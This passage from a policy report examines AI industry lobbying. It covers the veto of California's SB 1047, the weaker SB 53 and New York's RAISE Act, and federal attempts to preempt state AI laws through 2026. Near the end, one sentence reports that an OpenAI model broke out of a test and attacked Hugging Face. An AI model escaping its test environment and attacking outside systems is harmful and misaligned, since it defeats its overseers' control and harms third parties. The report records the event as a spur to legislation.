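In other ways the same totals are too low. Bloomberg Government's estimate leaves out the in-house lobbying that companies report. Nobody has to report general strategic advice, such as the help that the AI defence company TurbineOne buys from the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners. Glick's work at PJM does not appear in federal lobbying data either. The reports show that interest in AI policy has grown enormously since 2022, and that companies do most of the lobbying. But they are a poor measure of how hard the industry is fighting any particular restriction, and they cannot show whether the money changed a decision.

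### Which channels matter most?

Since so much influence leaves no public record, the expert interviews by Wei and colleagues are a useful supplement. Wei showed the experts, most of whom worked in the United States, a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI at the time. They chose these most often:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
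|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part directly in policymaking, for instance by lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing policy through researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for prestigious people and companies | 7 |
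| Media capture | Influencing policy through news coverage | 7 |

Lobbying reports cover only part of the second row. If these experts are right, the most widespread form of influence hardly appears in spending data. But the figures count how many interviews raised each channel, not how strong it was, and the two-interview gap between agenda-setting and advocacy means little. Wei and colleagues also excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. This probably made the interviewees more candid, but it left out the people who know most about what the companies do.

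The interviews also show how hard it would be to agree on what the public interest is, and therefore to prove capture. When Wei asked what AI regulation should achieve, the interviewees named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

Birhane and colleagues looked for influence in news reports instead. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to draw up the study's 27 mechanisms, which fall into five categories:

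- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations;
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in the companies they regulate;
- market influence, such as using a dominant position to set standards;
- evasion of the law, including retaliation against whistleblowers;
- influence over research and public debate, including the funding of research and the playing down of risks.

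The researchers found their 249 instances in 100 articles. Of these, 25 came from their existing collection of articles on capture, and the other 75 were a sample of Reuters reports on AI regulation.

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected themselves, but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. For moves between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. The Reuters sample is the better guide to ordinary news coverage, but not to how often lobbying happens, since most lobbying takes place in private and goes unreported.

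Nearly half of the 100 articles contained an argument that served to justify the industry's conduct. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% and complaints about red tape in 15%, followed by appeals to the national interest. Officials sometimes adopted such arguments, most often that regulation would make their economy less competitive.

The total of 249 depends heavily on judgement. Two researchers labelled each article separately, and they chose the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences through discussion. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. The second most common, after public messaging, was companies ignoring existing laws, such as copyright and privacy laws, or interpreting them in contentious ways. A company that breaks a law has not necessarily influenced the government that wrote it.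 Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether any of these tactics affected regulation.

### Do companies dominate public comments?

US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before making the rule final. Critics have worried that companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested part of this fear.

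The researchers collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI that ten federal agencies had issued. After removing mass-produced letters and anything shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other group. The researchers used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except private individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to the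 associations that represent them.

Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Of the 38 organisations that produced 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, a higher share than for universities or civil society groups.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. This is good evidence that corporate research does not overwhelm officials. It is weaker evidence against industry dominance in general, because a company that can meet officials privately has less need to cite research in a public comment. The researchers themselves think industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Counting citations also misses what developers know about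 their own unreleased models. Regulators may need this information most, and developers can assert it without citing anything.

The study could not test whether the comments changed anything, since many of the 40 proposals have not led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite several studies on other subjects in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But they also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments they rejected, particularly those from well-funded groups, perhaps to make the rule easier to defend in court.

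## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed when later bills passed?

SB 1047 was a California bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill also by Wiener. New York's governor signed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

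### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of these models that had received at least 3 × 10^25 operations of further training at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but not the dollar thresholds.

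SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited the developer from releasing the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

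Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a developer before any harm occurred.

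SB 1047 combined disclosure and audits with a limited power to block a release, but it did not require a licence. Each developer would have judged its own model first, and the state would have had to go to court if it disagreed.

### What the August amendments removed

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, and Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists what Wiener changed in mid-August. The amendments removed:

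- the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator, whose main tasks went to an existing agency;
- fines for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent threat;
- the threat of perjury charges for false statements about compliance;
- the duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which became a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases;
- a rule requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices.

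Some amendments strengthened the bill. Developers would now have to publish their protocols and audit reports, and auditors would have to follow binding regulations.

Anthropic had asked for many of the cuts. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written. The company thought the science of AI safety was too young for the state to decide what a good protocol should contain. It wanted companies to decide that themselves, but to share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

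The amendments gave Anthropic about half of what it wanted. They did not, for instance, extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days or remove the checks on cloud customers. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August 2024, Anthropic stopped just short of endorsing the bill, saying that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this.

### The campaign for a veto

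The Senate had passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to one, so opponents concentrated on Governor Newsom rather than the legislature. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress asked him to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, publicly opposed it the next day. According to The American Prospect, this appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill.

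Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), objected on 19 August that the tests and standards the amended bill relied on did not yet exist, and that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. They also feared that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies might influence the regulator to protect their own power. This last argument resembles Stigler's theory of regulation, although most of the large companies opposed the bill.

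The American Prospect, which was sympathetic to the bill, looked for a financial motive. It added up career donations from the largest contributors to Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, another of the eight. About $4.2 million came from AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill, or from their employees. But all three members represented parts of Silicon Valley and would have received large donations from these sources whatever their views on SB 1047.

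On 21 August 2024, OpenAI told Wiener that it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate frontier models. It warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, led the campaign to defeat the bill. It hired Jason Kinney, the lobbyist whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, formally lobbied in California for the first time, also through someone close to Newsom.

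The bill's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the service workers' union SEIU California, and many leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, endorsed it two days before the Assembly voted.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the bill's Assembly vote was six short of the threshold.

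On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. They complained that developers would be liable "regardless of culpability", although the amended bill required only reasonable care.

### What did Californians think of the bill?

Polls gave very different answers, depending on who had paid for them.

| Poll, 2024 | Support | Oppose |
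|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (AIPI), July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 62% | 25% |

AIPI favours AI regulation. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave arguments for and against the bill, but the question began by describing liability for developers who "did not take appropriate precautions". The August survey, reported in AIPI's *Poll*, also found that most voters did not want a less aggressive bill.

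The California Chamber of Commerce publicised the one poll that found more opposition to SB 1047 than support. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full question. It included the claims that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. It contained no argument in favour of the bill, and left out the fact that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, which few small start-ups could afford. Wiener called it the most manipulative poll question he had ever seen.

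The September poll is the most credible, because AIPI wrote the questions with Ball, a critic of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill after reading a short case for each side. When voters heard which public figures and organisations backed or opposed it, only 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. A majority evidently liked the idea, but some of that support was weak.

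### Why did Newsom veto it?

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

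Newsom's point about small models was correct, because the state could never have lowered the $100 million threshold by regulation. But by itself, that point is a reason to cover more models, which industry would have resisted even harder. SB 53, which Newsom signed, uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If regulating by size had been the decisive problem, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

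Newsom could reply that a crude threshold matters less when a law mainly requires disclosure. That is reasonable, but it means the burden on developers mattered more to him than the threshold. His demand for better evidence is more consistent with what he did later, since he convened a group of experts after the veto and SB 53 followed their report.

Industry pressure is a more plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom was already making the industry's main argument, that the bill could have a "chilling effect" on AI. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He also said that a decision like this one "depends on who the last person on the call was", which suggests that lobbyists with easy access to him could influence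 it.

Spending figures do little to explain the veto. Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, but on dozens of policies besides SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Google then reported spending more than $10.7 million in a single quarter, but CalMatters (2024) found that most of that money went to a campaign against two bills that would have made technology companies help fund journalism.

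Newsom was also willing to defy the industry. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, he signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children, which two technology trade groups had opposed. He signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills as well. Something about SB 1047 made him more receptive to the companies' objections.

Newsom's wider interests may explain this. The Los Angeles Times describes friendships with technology leaders going back to his time as mayor of San Francisco. Google's founders attended his wedding, and Salesforce's chief executive is godfather to his eldest child. Several technology executives and investors each gave more than $100,000 to help him survive a recall election. The industry is also a major source of jobs and tax revenue for California. Newsom begins his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based in the state.

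This is structural power, and it can work even if a threat to leave is empty. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that an exodus was "complete nonsense". But Newsom only had to believe that companies might leave, or that voters would blame him if one did. Pelosi and her colleagues had also made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject a Democratic bill.

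The most likely explanation is that Newsom already wanted to protect the industry's growth, and that lobbying strengthened this preference and made it safer to act on. He had shown the same preference in 2023 and 2024, when he vetoed union-backed bills to require a human operator in self-driving trucks. This does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nobody has shown that he would have signed SB 1047 if the companies had not lobbied.

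### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed

SB 53 addresses the same subject as SB 1047 but is much weaker. It made California the first US state to impose specific transparency obligations on AI companies, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the state does not set a standard they must meet. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

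Legislators weakened SB 53 in the final weeks before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 13 ways they narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would not have started until 2030. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. This is much better evidence of industry influence than anything known about the veto of SB 1047, because the legislature's own staff recorded the reason for the changes.

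SB 53 also included several provisions Anthropic had requested a year earlier, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and freedom for companies to decide what their safety plans contain. But it omitted shared liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, so in this respect the law is weaker than the one Anthropic had offered to accept.

Anthropic supported SB 53, but accounts differ on whether Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Government Technology calls them two of the bill's most vocal opponents, while Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* cites a Politico report that they did not publicly oppose it. The Assembly committee's list of opponents supports Politico's account, since it names trade groups but neither company. Two of those groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and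 the Chamber of Progress, asked Newsom to veto the bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Some large AI companies belong to these groups, so they could sound moderate while their associations fought the bill.

SB 53 passed the Assembly with 59 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and the Senate by a final vote of 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 therefore had the two-thirds support in both houses needed to override a veto, although the legislature has not overridden one for decades.

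The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was considerably stronger than SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. An industry super PAC later targeted the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly.

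In early December, while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign New York's RAISE Act, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had focused their lobbying in the state on bills like it. Hochul signed the act later that month, after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026. New York governors often make such deals, which give a bill's opponents another chance to weaken it after the legislature has voted. The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

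| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same computing threshold, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, also above $500 million in revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
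| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped | Dropped after the legislature had passed it |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who lobbied | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups against; Anthropic for amendments | Anthropic for; trade groups against | Alphabet and Meta, among others |
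| Main late changes | New regulator and fines for harmless violations removed | Audits removed, fines cut, revenue threshold raised | Release ban removed, fines cut, oversight office added |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Signed and amended, due to take effect in January 2027 |

Both surviving laws have also faced attempts to override them from Washington.

### Did the industry block restraint or set its strength?

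The industry's opponents can fairly say that the companies were not powerful enough to block AI legislation, even in a state whose governor admired them. Wiener introduced SB 53 within months of the veto, and it became law although the trade groups still opposed it. The veto may even have helped, since it led to the expert report on which he based the new bill.

SB 53 mainly asks leading developers to publish plans like those several of them had already adopted voluntarily, and its maximum fine is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The measures most likely to cost developers money or delay a product were dropped. In both states, they had support in the legislature but were removed as a bill approached the governor's desk. This sequence best fits the view that the industry can't always prevent restraint but has a lot of influence over how strong it is.

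Lobbying need not explain all of this weakening. Newsom wanted a lighter law anyway, and a legislator whose bill has just been vetoed will naturally ask for less the next time. Disclosure might also lead to stricter rules if companies' incident reports alarm the public. But SB 53 will be harder to tighten than SB 1047 would have been. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year. Legislators removed a similar power from SB 53, so the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's scope, starting in 2027. Each change will need a new bill, which the companies can fight again.

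## Has the industry succeeded in overriding state AI laws?

By early December 2026, after more than eighteen months of trying, the AI industry and its allies still had no federal law that overrides state AI laws. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January. Preemption also now requires larger concessions. In 2025 its supporters offered no federal rules in exchange, while by September 2026 senators were discussing giving the federal government the power to block the release of dangerous models.

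### Why companies want one federal rule

A federal law can override state laws in two ways. A floor sets a minimum standard and leaves stricter state laws in force, while a ceiling overrides those too. Companies that want the same rules in every state need a ceiling.

They argue publicly that complying with conflicting laws would be costly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025).

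This argument has some merit. Developers spend heavily to train a model and then sell the same one in every state, so a state that regulates training does so for the whole country. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, therefore think the case for federal rules is stronger for model development than for uses of AI such as mortgage decisions or self-driving cars.

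Other industries have also asked Congress to override state laws. Carmakers fought California's emission limits in the 1960s, then treated them as a special case. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own limits, the carmakers asked for national standards. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules and let only California apply for an exception. Food manufacturers lobbied for preemption in the late 1980s, when many states were considering laws on nutrition labels. They got it, along with tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change.

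So far, AI companies have faced less of a patchwork of state laws than carmakers feared. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws on AI, but most were narrow. For example, 22 states banned using AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 16 set up bodies to study AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025 that only Colorado had imposed extensive duties on developers.

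California, New York and Illinois have since passed safety laws for frontier developers, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls their transparency provisions substantially identical. Where the laws differ, a company can usually satisfy all of them by obeying the strictest. For most safety incidents, a developer that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also meets California's 15-day one.

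This makes compliance easier, but it also lets the strictest state set the rule for everyone, and companies have to defeat strict bills in many places to prevent that. Suppose that ten states each consider a strict bill, and that the industry has a 90% chance of defeating each one. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all ten is only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

With a federal ceiling on state AI laws, the industry needs to win only once, rather than state by state. It may not even need to win the debate over the federal rule, because Congress often fails to write one.

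Overriding state AI laws without setting federal rules is deregulation, because it removes existing protections and forbids new ones without replacing them. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress has overridden state laws on a new technology, it has typically put a federal rule in their place. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there.

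Congress doesn't need to ban state laws in advance to deal with a bad one. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, although experts broadly agreed that the food posed no extra risk. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill replacing it with a much weaker national standard.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes. But Senate rules require every provision of this type of bill to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal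 (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the wording also put $42 billion of broadband money at risk.

The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it too.

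Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, led a group of Republican governors against it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 of them among the opponents, along with 40 state attorneys general and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) notes that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican in the House, also criticized it. Parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to Congress as well. One of them, Megan Garcia, had sued the maker of a chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide.

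Many of these opponents had more at stake than the scattered public in Olson's theory. Governors and attorneys general would have lost existing powers. Tennessee's country music industry would have lost the ELVIS Act, a state law against using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws or feared losing their states' internet grants.

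In late June 2025, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain laws, including those protecting children and musicians. Critics objected that even exempt laws would lose their exemption if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole clause. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with Cruz voting in favour. The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, opposed Trump's wider bill.

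The industry was stronger than the margin suggests. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. Jim Steyer, whose children's group Common Sense Media opposed the moratorium, agreed that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could delete the clause by voting with the Democrats. Once four had evidently defected, the rest had little to gain by defending an unpopular measure that was going to lose.

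### The defence bill and the executive order

Sacks tried again in November with the annual defence bill, this time alongside House majority leader Steve Scalise. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), technology lobbyists also pressed for the clause, and its supporters wanted to prevent regulation in New York and California. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so anyone who objects to one clause risks holding up the rest.

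But a defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support. In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any clause overriding state AI laws. Several Republicans also resisted, including Senator Josh Hawley, a populist critic of large technology companies, and some of the governors who had fought the moratorium. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* also names parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers as opponents. On 2 December, Scalise admitted that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

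Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that this loss might be the more damaging of the two. The industry's allies had now failed both with a bill that needed no Democratic votes and with one that needed them.

Trump acted without Congress nine days later. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, relied on lawsuits and money:

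- The attorney general had to set up a team of lawyers, the AI Litigation Task Force, with no other job than contesting states' AI laws.
- States with "onerous" AI laws would lose some federal broadband money, namely the funds not needed for building networks.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress, but leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

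The exemptions addressed some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. But they limited only what the White House would propose to Congress, and did not protect the exempted state laws from the task force.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued from the start that Trump had no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law either.

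The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which required developers to take reasonable care that their systems did not cause discrimination in areas such as jobs and housing. Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". At the end of November, it was still uncertain whether a court would rule on the administration's legal theories before Congress passed a law.

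### The bargains of 2026

Events in 2026 made some federal regulation more attractive to Republicans. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. In June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. Bullock argues that this improvised decision showed why Congress needed to pass a proper law.

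Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, citing Mythos, and on 4 June they published a draft, the Great American AI Act. Two days earlier, OpenAI had proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

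The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", without saying how this differed from preemption.

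The draft might have overridden many other state laws as well. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does and not just at its wording. The Supreme Court did this in 2012, when it struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which states could not do. By the same reasoning, a state could not save a rule about training by presenting it as a rule about sales. Bullock thought the draft would probably override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly state laws on chatbot safety.

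Bullock worried more about laws that states had not yet passed. As AI becomes more dangerous, states might pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026, and the draft would have forbidden them. Bullock considered the draft's federal rules the best anyone had introduced, but thought the preemption clause made the whole draft worse than nothing.

Safety groups attacked the same clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, complained that the draft turned the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum.

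Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier safety parts and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The new clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children, and their rules for people and companies that use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets.

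Those states would lose their laws, but the federal replacement is stricter in important ways. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and the Secretary of Commerce could temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Trahan's office. Several safety organisations also praised the narrower clause.

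The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, while the FRONTIER Act's would be permanent. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also points out that state laws would be preempted immediately, although the new auditing system would take years to build. Permanent preemption is risky in a field that changes this fast. According to the sponsors' summary, a federal official could raise the thresholds that determine which developers the act covers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress might have to amend the act before anyone could regulate them in these three areas.

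The bill went to two House committees. Trahan, Obernolte and eight colleagues urged House leaders to advance AI legislation in September, after an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

By then, Senate negotiators were considering a bigger exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would override state AI laws, but it would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The senators had not published a text, and disagreement remained over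 who should test the models. The proposal was still a large shift for Cruz, who a year earlier had tried to stop states from regulating AI without proposing any federal safety rules.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), and the bargain has already moved further from what the industry wanted. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. Two other Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy also released a proposal in November that would keep stricter state laws.

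| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May–July 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years and later five | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties in three areas of frontier safety, permanently | Similar duties, plus emergency power to suspend a model |
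| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, with no text published | Duty to prevent catastrophes, power to block releases |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | A national minimum |

Safety groups like a federal floor because it would leave state rules in place, but that may also make it hard to enact. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears many state rules more than any single federal one. Under a floor, AI companies would have to follow both federal and state rules, so they have little reason to support it. Trump can still veto a bill, and Republican senators can block one with 41 votes.

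A federal floor could also lead to new lawsuits over which state laws are more protective. For example, a state might demand faster incident reports than the federal law but impose smaller fines. If the federal law does not say how to compare the two, companies will probably ask the courts to do so.

### Did the threat of preemption weaken state laws?

Federal threats could have weakened state AI laws even though Congress never overrode them. A state legislator may see no point in fighting for a bill that the federal government could soon override, or may soften it to avoid a lawsuit.

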